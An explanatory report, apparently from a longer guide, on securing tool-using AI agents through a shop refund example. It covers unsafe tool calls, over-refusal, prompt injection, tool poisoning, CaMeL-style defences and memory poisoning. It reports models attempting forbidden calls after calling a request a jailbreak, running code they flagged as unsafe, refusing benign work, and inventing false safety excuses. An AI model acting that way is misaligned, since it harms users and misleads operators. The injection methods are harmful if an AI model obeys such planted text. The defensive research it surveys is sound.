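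Claude's lead comes mostly from not calling tools, which was the case in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the models' safety reasoning is similarly limited once they start using tools. That is hard to conclude from this design, because in four of the six fields any call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden. A model that applied the rules perfectly would have made few calls for these requests.

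### What enforcement changed

In a third of the runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks in all six models, by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM), but didn't eliminate them. If silent monitoring made no difference, as the study's comparison suggests, the pooled figures imply that GLM still leaked in roughly a third of the runs with this software.

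The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with enforcement as without it. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches harm without detectably deterring attempts, though they note that their samples could have missed a deterrent effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. But the experiment could hardly have found deterrence of any size, because a model learned about the enforcement only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

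In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the user's message was a jailbreak and that it would follow good security practice. It then tried to read four live passwords and access keys, on the assumption that the tools' access controls would check whether the user had permission. The attempt failed only because those controls were enforced.

### How far to trust the GAP results

The simulated tools returned all their data to any caller, so the benchmark measures what models attempt. A real hospital or bank might have blocked many of the calls. The rules that scored the calls are part of the researchers' own enforcement library, so a flawed rule would distort both the safety scores and the enforcement results. The rules flagged 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests across all models, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Cartagena and Teixeira tested only English, with one user request per conversation.

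Fixed text patterns determined whether a reply counted as a refusal. Their classifications matched those of GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models under test, on 97.1% of the replies it checked, and most of the mismatches were refusals that the patterns had missed. Even accurate refusal counts can be a misleading measure of harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests, while a science agent built on it refused 8.7%. Yet attacks succeeded slightly less often against the agent (1.3%) than against GPT-6-Luna itself (2.7%).

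The most awkward limit is that the benchmark scores the text of the last reply, after all the tool calls have finished. Some of the 219 cases may therefore be runs in which a model looked something up, saw that it was confidential and declined to pass it on. The forbidden lookup still happened in those runs, but that is less alarming than a model claiming to refuse while exporting a file.

### Later tests on other models

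*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) largely removes the doubt about whether models refuse before or after seeing a fetched page. The study gave seven small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) a harmful request, a web address and a tool to fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn, before it had seen the page, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to the page's contents.

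Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took the harmful requests that each of five open-weight models refused in plain chat and posed matching requests in separate runs with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call. A safety-reinforced system prompt lowered the rate in every model, but only to 39% in Qwen3-14B, the worst of the five. The requests in the tool runs named specific tools, so they differed from the chat requests in wording as well as in tool access.

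Rodríguez and colleagues separated the steps more carefully in eight open-weight models. Telling a model that it was an agent barely changed how often it refused. Showing it the relevant tools reduced refusals, even when it was instructed to answer in words, and instructing it to make the call reduced them further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the scoring method also changed when the tools appeared, from a model judging the text to software looking for the calls.

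Cartagena and Teixeira guessed that models choose words and tool calls by partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly reached the words. Later work supports a similar view. When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful, but the models needed a much stronger signal before they refused. Gupta and colleagues found that a weaker internal refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five of their models. However, restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated fewer than 35% of the unsafe calls in four of the models.

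The evidence on commercial models since GAP is more limited but more encouraging. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) measured an increase in refusal failures of only about 4 points in five proprietary models that handle images. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap varies between models, and a shop can't infer it from how often a model refuses in chat. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful chat requests, one of the highest rates in its group, but had the largest gap.

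### Refusing legitimate requests

The opposite error is over-refusal, declining a request that the assistant should have carried out. Measured rates vary widely with the requests. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on legitimate biology research questions, and three of them refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign questions but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so risk alone can't explain its refusals.

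Agents over-refuse too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether models proceed with an action or hold back when an agent must choose. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. That is nearly the reverse of the GAP results, so neither benchmark can predict which error the shop's own assistant will make more often.

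Cautious system prompts make over-refusal worse, and an attacker can exploit that. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in documents that agents read while doing legitimate work. With an ordinary prompt, the warning stopped Gemini 3 Flash on 9.8% of 51 tasks. A prompt that put caution first raised that to 86.3%, although the model still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no warning. The same change raised the rate from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. In the shop, someone could block Lena's refund by getting a false legal notice into her order record.

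Safety language can also lead models to give false explanations. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), such language made four models more likely to invent a safety reason when a tool had failed. An operator who believes such an explanation may loosen a safety rule instead of fixing the database connection.

Lena will complain if the assistant refuses her a refund she is owed, but a customer who talks it into a refund he isn't owed will keep quiet, so the shop is tempted to loosen the rules. It might delete the cautious lines from its system prompt and add some that encourage quick tool use. In the GAP tests, removing the safety lines cut GPT-5.2's safe-call rate from 73% to 31%, and adding the encouragement cut it to 16%. The shop's numbers would differ, but removing the safety lines made all six models tested less safe.

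Retraining can have the same side effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that had learned to answer in words when it should have called a tool. Removing the training examples responsible fixed this, but on a set of 240 requests that no available tool suited, the model then made calls on 33 more than it had before any of this training. The removed examples had also taught it to decline when it should. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse problem in two models, where strengthening the internal refusal signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

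The trade-off isn't fixed, though. OpenAI claims that Astra reduced both errors at once. Xiao recovered much of the lost work by labelling how trustworthy each piece of text was and telling agents to check warnings against official records. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. The experiment supplied correct labels, which a real shop would have to produce itself. After any change, the shop needs to retest with both harmful and legitimate requests, because complaints would also fall if the assistant had started agreeing to everything.

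### What refusal can be relied on for

Limits on tools don't affect what a model writes from its own knowledge, which is the best argument for better training. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly without using the tool. Training can also cover harmful requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

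Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. Of the other four, one made noticeably fewer harmless calls, two stopped making them and one produced garbled output. The results are promising but preliminary, because each model was trained only once. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest rating the tool calls themselves during training, which would address the gap more directly.

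The argument for enforcement outside the model is the same as for the £60 limit, which is that code gives the same answer no matter how a customer phrases a request or how often he repeats it. Good test results can't guarantee that a trained tendency will be as consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

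The shop can reasonably rely on refusal to make improper attempts rarer and to turn down requests that no rule covers, such as one for help writing threats to a courier. It shouldn't rely on refusal to keep one customer out of another's orders. When measuring how often the assistant refuses, the shop should count a request as refused only if the log shows that no forbidden call went out.

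## How do tools end up doing what nobody authorised?

When a model sends a forbidden tool call, whether it runs depends on the software that receives it. Often that software checks only that the tool exists and that the call has the right format. It then runs the call with all the authority the business gave the assistant, even if the person behind the request has none, a problem much older than language models.

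### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote it and Tymshare lost its billing records.

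Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever someone created another sensitive file. He preferred a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for his own output file but would have none for the billing file.

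The shop's assistant is in the compiler's position. It runs on a single service account (an account for software instead of a person) that can read every order and refund any of them up to £60. Lena may see only her own orders, but every call the assistant makes for her carries the shop's full authority. An order number in an email works like the file name in Hardy's story, because it identifies an order without showing that the sender has any right to it. The assistant is also easier to misuse than the compiler was, because a courier's note can change what it does even though it isn't working for the courier.

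### One refund in full

Lena paid £40 for her kettle. The assistant's refund call contains an order number, an amount and an account to pay. The tool permission covers only whether the assistant may call the refund tool, which is always allowed because refunds are part of its job. The shop needs to check whether this customer may have this order refunded for this amount, and only once.

| Question | Where the check runs | Attack it stops |
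|---|---|---|
| May the assistant call the refund tool? | In the software that gives the model its list of tools | A planted instruction to use a tool the assistant shouldn't have, such as one that deletes orders |
| Does this order belong to this customer? | In the refund service, which compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer | A stranger quotes Lena's order number |
| Is this the amount the customer paid? | In the refund service, which looks up the payment | A £55 claim for a £40 kettle |
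| Has the shop already refunded it? | In the payment records, which check and record the refund in one step | Repeated claims, including two sent at the same moment |
| Is the money going back to the buyer? | In the refund service, which takes the account from the original payment | A courier's note redirects the money |

The £60 limit alone would stop none of the attacks in the last four rows.

The customer's identity has to come from the login system. If the model fills in the customer number as part of the call, anyone who can mislead the model can get it to enter Lena's. People can also forge a sender's address, so the shop might answer an emailed claim with a link that requires a login. A fixed rule can't establish whether the kettle was cracked, so the shop also needs a photograph, a returned kettle or a decision to accept some dishonest claims.

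### Frameworks that check the tool but not the request

Many businesses build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes calls from the model to the tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. (A "capability gate" here is a tool permission, so "capability" has a different meaning from Hardy's.) The study looked for code that checks the actual values in a call before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check fails.

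LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the business approved the values the model passes to those tools. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They may check that an account number is text, but not that the business wants to pay that account. Stripe's toolkit lets a business restrict the types of action and the scope of its access key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

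To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call to stand in for the output of a misled model. The call instructed the system to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code ran it against a mock payment system, but a prototype called ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on the merchant's list.

ScopeGate denies a call unless it passes every check. A rule must cover the tool, restricted arguments must have approved values, and any sum must be within a limit. Some calls also need an idempotency key, which lets a payment system recognise a repeated request. The business, not the model, sets the rules. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why its calls were refused and tried again. In a separate test it allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten trials can't rule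 out a false-positive rate as high as about 26%.

The prepared attacks exposed a fail-open bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and any test of whether NaN is greater than a limit is false. A rule that blocks amounts greater than £60 therefore lets NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by requiring the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and the limit, so the check rejects anything else. The shop's own £60 check could easily contain the same mistake.

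Even the corrected version wouldn't fully answer the shop's question. As published, it compares the refund amount with a fixed ceiling, so it would allow a £55 refund on a £40 kettle. It also checks only that an idempotency key is present, so a second claim with a new key would pass unless the payment system tracks refunds by order.

This is one independent researcher's work, and it isn't evidence that the frameworks are defective, because they leave authorisation to the businesses that use them. Mellafe Zuvic also did not examine Stripe's own servers. However, a developer may see a list of permitted tools and wrongly assume that authorisation is finished. A companion test by the same author suggests how often the missing check would matter. When a planted instruction presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average,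 compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Shops that handle thousands of routine emails have a reason to choose the cheaper models.

### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on commercial agents whose code isn't public.

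One agent helped programmers fix bugs. Anyone who could view a project could file a bug report, and when the project's owner added a special tag, the agent read the report, examined a copy of the code and proposed a repair. The report format allows text that disappears when a browser displays the page, and the agent read an attacker's hidden instructions in the raw text. The developers argued that an owner who applied the tag had consented to everything the agent then did, but the owner had seen only an ordinary bug report.

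The agent could also run commands on its host computer. Its developers had approved certain commands and banned certain options, and software enforced these rules by pattern matching. Some approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the testers could run any code using only approved commands. The environment also had more permissions than it needed, including access to stored copies of other customers' projects. A bug report on one project could therefore lead to the theft of another customer's project.

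Monitoring didn't catch the activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The agent also gave detailed feedback on failed attempts, so an attacker could practise on their own project first.

The other product let customers build agents and add their own tools. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen ran customers' tools without involving a model, so refusal training could not have protected it. Storage also persisted between sessions, which could expose one customer's files to another.

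Two unnamed products can't show how common these faults are, and the testers had access to the first agent's source code, though they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. The tests do show why the two safeguards were weak. A reviewer can't consent to text that he can't see, and a pattern covers only the dangerous commands its author knew about. The shop has the same problem if a colleague approves a refund after reading an email as her mail program displays it. (Approval has other weaknesses, which come up under escalation.)

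### When every call looks permitted

A tool call can pass a check on which tool is used and still have dangerous parameters. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences against indirect prompt injection and traces how attacks got past them. In one test, a user asked a banking agent to return a payment of 10.00 to a friend. A defence called IsolateGPT approved a sensible plan to read recent transactions and then send money. But one of the transactions contained a planted instruction, which led the model to try to send 100.00 to the attacker. IsolateGPT allowed this because the plan included sending money, and it didn't check the recipient or the amount. A forged record in the agent's memory can trigger the same kind of call.

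A sequence of individually harmless tool calls can also cause harm. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An attacker files a report in a public project, asking for information from a private one. The assistant, working for a user with access to both, reads the report, reads the private project and posts a public comment. The user is entitled to do each of these things, but together they publish private data.

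The same thing can happen without an attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. The agent is allowed to read both emails and write to Marco, but it mustn't include Priya's figures in the reply. A check that looks at one call at a time can't enforce that unless it tracks where the contents came from.

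### Tools whose descriptions carry instructions

A model needs a description of a tool before it can use it, and that description enters the same stream of tokens as the rest of the model's input. Whoever writes the description can therefore put instructions in it. For example, the description of a currency converter could instruct the model to include the customer's details in every call. This attack is called tool poisoning. The tool's code may contain nothing malicious, and the attack can work before anyone calls the tool, because the model reads the descriptions when it chooses between tools.

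The risk grows when businesses use other people's tools. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool servers, or load "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or loading. Among the flagged skills, 26% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code during installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

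Ox sells protection against this kind of threat, and these percentages describe components it had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely a randomly chosen server is to be poisoned. They suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many bad skills. Ox also reports that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't verify the code or see when it changes. A shop that approves a server's description in March may be using a different one in April unless its software compares the two.

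Tests of agent defences often leave out attacks hidden in tool descriptions. The review by Ji and colleagues treats these descriptions as trustworthy and plants attacks only in what tools return, so good results there are weak evidence of protection against a poisoned server.

### Least privilege and default deny

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. They advise limiting each database query to what the user could see through the ordinary application, before any result reaches the model. AWS has a commercial interest in such controls, but following this advice would prevent a stranger from getting Lena's address through the order lookup, however persuasive his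 email was.

Refunds are harder because customers don't have permission to issue them, so the assistant has to use some of the shop's authority. The shop could narrow that authority by having its software give the assistant a reference that stands for Lena's kettle order, works only in her conversation, and has the amount and account already fixed. Such a reference is close to Hardy's capability. The model can still be misled into refunding the kettle when it shouldn't, but it can't refund anyone else's order.

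The same guidance recommends a default-deny policy, under which software blocks every call that no rule permits. This policy is weak if the rules are wrong or too loose. Eykholt and colleagues also analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that relies heavily on lists of permitted users and tools. Its rules apply at several levels, and the order of precedence is complicated, so users may misconfigure the rules or loosen them to get work done.

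Progent, a default-deny system from 2025, can use a language model to write the rules for each task. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models, mostly small, each writing the rules for its own agent. The rules let attacks through for 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents attempted under attack, and agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with these rules.

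*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that disguises a forbidden action as an authorised step so that the rule-writing model will permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of standard ones. The lower rate is mildly encouraging, but the researchers suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tested one weak agent with one hand-written attack, and their company builds security tools of this type.

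### Separating private data, untrusted text and outside communication

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this attack. Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, covers more attacks because it includes any ability to change things, not only outside communication.

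The shop could apply these rules by splitting its assistant in two. One model would read the emails without any tools and produce only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Separate software would then handle the refund. A planted instruction might make the model choose the wrong reason, but the instruction's text couldn't reach the refund tool. If the model could also pass on a free-text summary, the summary could contain the instruction. But the shop would need a person to handle any request that doesn't fit the list. The security company Sophos acknowledges in an article contributed to SC Media that the features businesses want push agents towards having all three properties, and that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful.

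Information-flow control applies a similar rule to each run instead of the whole agent. Software attaches labels to data, carries them forward to anything derived from that data, and checks them before a tool runs. Anything that depends on untrusted text stays untrusted. Anything that draws on two documents is readable only by people who could read both. In the email example, the reply to Marco draws on a message that Alex and Priya may read and one that Alex and Marco may read:

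{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send it to Marco automatically. In the GitHub case, it blocks a public comment only when the agent has read both untrusted and private material. Work that stays within public projects, or within private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

How well labels work depends on how they are assigned. GitHub's tool server labels material from private projects "trusted", so an outsider's message that a colleague had pasted into one would be wrongly labelled. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that its framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and that once an untrusted item enters a run, everything after it normally counts as untrusted. In the shop, every conversation begins with a customer's email, which is untrusted, so a refund tool that rejected untrusted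 contexts would reject every claim or send it to a person.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines data labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. If Lena's request were trusted, the process would work like this:

1. A planning model receives her request, but no orders or notes, and writes a short program: find the order, read the delivery note, issue the refund.
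2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires someone to interpret the note, a second model with no tools reads it and returns a value, such as "damaged".
4. The software labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each call, the software compares the labels with the shop's policy.

The courier can influence the value "damaged", but he can't add a step to the program. That separation comes from an earlier design by Willison. *CaMeLoT* points out that it isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can still corrupt a value used in a legitimate call. The labels would let the policy block the refund if the payment account had come from the note.

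The table compares CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, which gives agents simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each cell shows the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | Model and source | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3, its developers' figures as given by Narisetty and colleagues | not given → 0% | 84% → 77% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues | 15.6% → 1.2% | 80% → 60% |
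| CaMeL | 15 open-weight models, Xu and colleagues | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59% → 25% |
| Progent, rules written by people | GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues | 15.6% → 0% | 80% → 72% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues | 15.6% → 2.7% | 80% → 77% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 15 open-weight models, Xu and colleagues | 16.7% → 4.9% | 59% → 44% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | Qwen2.5-7B, Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45% → 27% |

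The rows aren't strictly comparable. The task figures attributed to Narisetty and colleagues come from runs under attack, while the others come from ordinary runs. The GPT-4o test of CaMeL ran with everything that needed manual configuration switched off, which probably weakened CaMeL's policy checks. The perfect score for Progent's human-written rules depended on the rule writers knowing the benchmark well. Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival design.

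CaMeL's protection worked well in all three tests, but it reduced task completion by 7 to 34 percentage points. Much of the loss occurred because the planning model struggled to write a program before it had seen any data. One small model failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of episodes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs documentation of each tool's output format, though a developer has to write this only once. A fixed plan also suits some tasks poorly. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 25% of the travel tasks, compared with 70% for the undefended agent, but the two completed almost the same share of office tasks. Better models may lose less, since o3 lost far fewer tasks than GPT-4o, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

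Results on new attacks are similar. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new test cases, on which CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of the tasks. A detector called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks but completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages would fit a set of about 40 cases, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may be two attacks.

The overhead of these defences depends heavily on the setting. With CaMeL, GPT-4o used fewer tokens but took 17.3 seconds per task instead of 5.0. CaMeL more than tripled token use on the open-weight models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied such defences to agents that operate a computer's screen, where 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow design. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences added overhead, and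 that most of the 41 couldn't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read.

### How attacks got past the defences

Ji and colleagues went through the logs of successful attacks and found six root causes:

- The defence allowed the wrong tool. One system chose an attacker's market-analysis tool because it resembled the genuine one.
- It allowed the right tool with the wrong parameters, as in the banking example.
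- Outside text reached a model that was supposed to be isolated from it.
- A checking model made a bad judgement. One accepted the creation of a new account as a possible step towards comparing investments.
- The policy had a hole. For a request to pay a bill, model-written rules restricted which file the agent could read, but not whom it could pay.
- Training didn't carry over. A model trained to resist instructions in documents did poorly when they arrived in tool results.

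CaMeL's separation of its planning model from untrusted text was sound in principle, but it failed because the system did not treat error messages as untrusted. The planning model wrote a program that tried to turn a restaurant review into a number. The program crashed, and the software sent the error message back to the planning model for repair. The message quoted the review, which contained a planted instruction, and the model added the attacker's booking to its new program.

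The researchers then rewrote attacks to use the same tools as the user's task, and the success rate against CaMeL rose from 0.95% to 1.90%. The comparison is loose because a language model judged the rewritten attacks, while AgentDojo's own checks judged the originals.

Even a flawless version of CaMeL would have limits. Narisetty and colleagues note that it doesn't try to stop planted text from producing a misleading answer. In the shop, a false delivery note could still make the assistant tell Lena that her kettle had arrived intact.

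### Adoption, and the customer as attacker

The Sophos article, written after April 2026, found no mainstream agent product that had adopted CaMeL or the earlier two-model design. Microsoft has come closest with related methods. In May 2026 it added FIDES to its Agent Framework, including an option that keeps untrusted text away from the main model. It also worked with GitHub on label checks in a command-line coding assistant. Both features are experimental and off by default, and the coding assistant enforces policies only for some of GitHub's tools.

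Even if these designs were more widely adopted, the shop would still be at risk from customers trying to steal from it, because the designs, like Claude Code's classifier, were built to trust the user. The design that Xu and colleagues propose allows a payment only if details such as the recipient and the amount appear in the user's request, and no attack succeeded in 13,935 test episodes. But a customer who writes "refund order 1002, £40" has supplied those details, whether or not order 1002 is his.

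CaMeL or labels could protect Lena's conversation from the courier's note. The shop still depends on its refund service for protection against a dishonest customer. The service looks up the owner, the price and any earlier refund in its own records rather than taking them from the email.

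## How do memory boundaries fail?

CaMeL and data labels protect a single run, but the assistant may store part of what it read during that run. A stranger's text can then reappear weeks later in a conversation that contains no suspicious email, often with no record of where it came from.

### What an assistant remembers with

Deployed assistants combine several kinds of memory.

| Memory | What it holds in the shop | How long it lasts |
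|---|---|---|
| Current context | Lena's email, the order record and everything else the model is reading now | One conversation |
| Context summary | A shortened version of a conversation that has grown too long for the model | The rest of the conversation, or longer if the software saves it |
| Saved facts | "Lena prefers email to phone calls" | Until someone deletes them |
| Retrieval store | Old conversations and notes, which software searches for passages relevant to a new message | Months or years |
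| Cache | Recent answers and database results, kept so that the software needn't fetch them again | Usually seconds to hours |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways for content to enter long-term memory. Someone can tell the agent to remember it. The system prompt can tell the agent to save whatever seems useful. Software can summarise a long conversation and keep the summary. Some agents write up a finished task as a procedure for next time. In all but the first case, a model decides what is worth keeping, so an attacker can get text stored by making it look useful.

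Memory has to maintain boundaries between users, between sessions, and between trusted and untrusted sources. Lena's address shouldn't appear in her neighbour's conversation, and the assistant shouldn't later attribute a courier's note to Lena. The boundary between sessions can fail without an attacker. If a human colleague lets Lena return one kettle after the deadline and the assistant stores this as "late returns are fine for Lena", it has turned an exception made in one conversation into a standing rule.

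### Leaks between users

Companies often keep many customers' data in one database and separate it with a tenant filter, a condition in each query that limits the results to one customer, or tenant. A retrieval store searches by similarity, so when a customer named Lena writes about a cracked kettle, the closest matches may include her neighbour's complaint about the same product. The software has to exclude the neighbour's entries before the results reach the language model. If a programmer leaves the filter out of a query, it will return other people's data, and the results may look normal because they are relevant.

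Caches can leak in a similar way. A cache stores each answer under a key. If the key is only the question, a customer who asks "Where is my order?" gets the answer meant for whichever customer asked last. The key has to include the customer's identity.

A system can look up the right user's data and still receive someone else's. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. By OpenAI's account, its servers shared a pool of connections to a cache. Because of a bug in an open-source library, a request cancelled at the wrong moment could leave its reply in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI's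 repairs included a second check that data from the cache belonged to the user who had requested it.

In June 2025, the work-management company Asana found a similar leak in its MCP server, which gives AI assistants access to customers' projects and tasks. A bug could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. Like the earlier leak, this one did not depend on fooling a language model. Asana took the server offline after finding the bug.

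### How a planted memory takes effect

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in stored memory so that they affect later behaviour. Suppose a gift message leads the assistant to record that Lena wants copies of her replies sent to a second address. A month later, Lena asks about another order, the software retrieves the record, and the assistant sends a copy of its reply to a stranger.

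For this to work, the assistant has to write the record, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given written) × P(act, given retrieved)

An assistant that stores 90% of planted records, retrieves half of those and acts on a quarter of what it retrieves would do what the attacker wants for about 11% of planted records. The 90% write rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A defence at any of the three stages can reduce the attacker's success.

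*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage for six commercial and open-weight models in May 2026. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and could not access its memory or later conversations. The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a real-world type of document, such as a news article, a legal filing or code, with a false memory to plant. Where they could, they imitated how each assistant displays documents and saves memories. For the later stages, they placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and opened new conversations, half of them on a related topic.

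The table covers cases where an agent receives false memories meant to change its actions, then a request on a related topic. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
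| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The study's own end-to-end estimates for these cases are somewhat lower, from 3.0% to 66.0%. Multiplying the stage rates gives the exact end-to-end rate only if each stage is measured on the cases that passed the one before. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages on a common set of memories, including ones that a given model might never have stored, which probably explains much of the difference.

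Claude Sonnet 4.6's low total comes almost entirely from the first stage. Once a false memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. When the new conversation was about something else, attacks succeeded end to end at most 5% of the time for every model, because the software seldom retrieved the memory and the model usually ignored it. This low rate offers limited protection, since an attacker who wants to influence refunds needs the memory to surface only when someone asks for a refund.

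The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the simulations, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't estimate how often a new attack would work. The surrounding software also affects how much a model stores. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a ChatGPT-like set-up, but less in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini.

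### The same poison in different memory systems

Dash and colleagues ran two agents on the same language model, which helps isolate the effect of the memory design. OpenClaw wrote 34% of planted instructions to memory, and 17% of those influenced a later session. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, wrote 67%, and 65% of those influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for attacks on OpenClaw and 43% for attacks on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and puts its saved memory into every new session, which makes it better at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw looks in memory only when the model calls a search tool.

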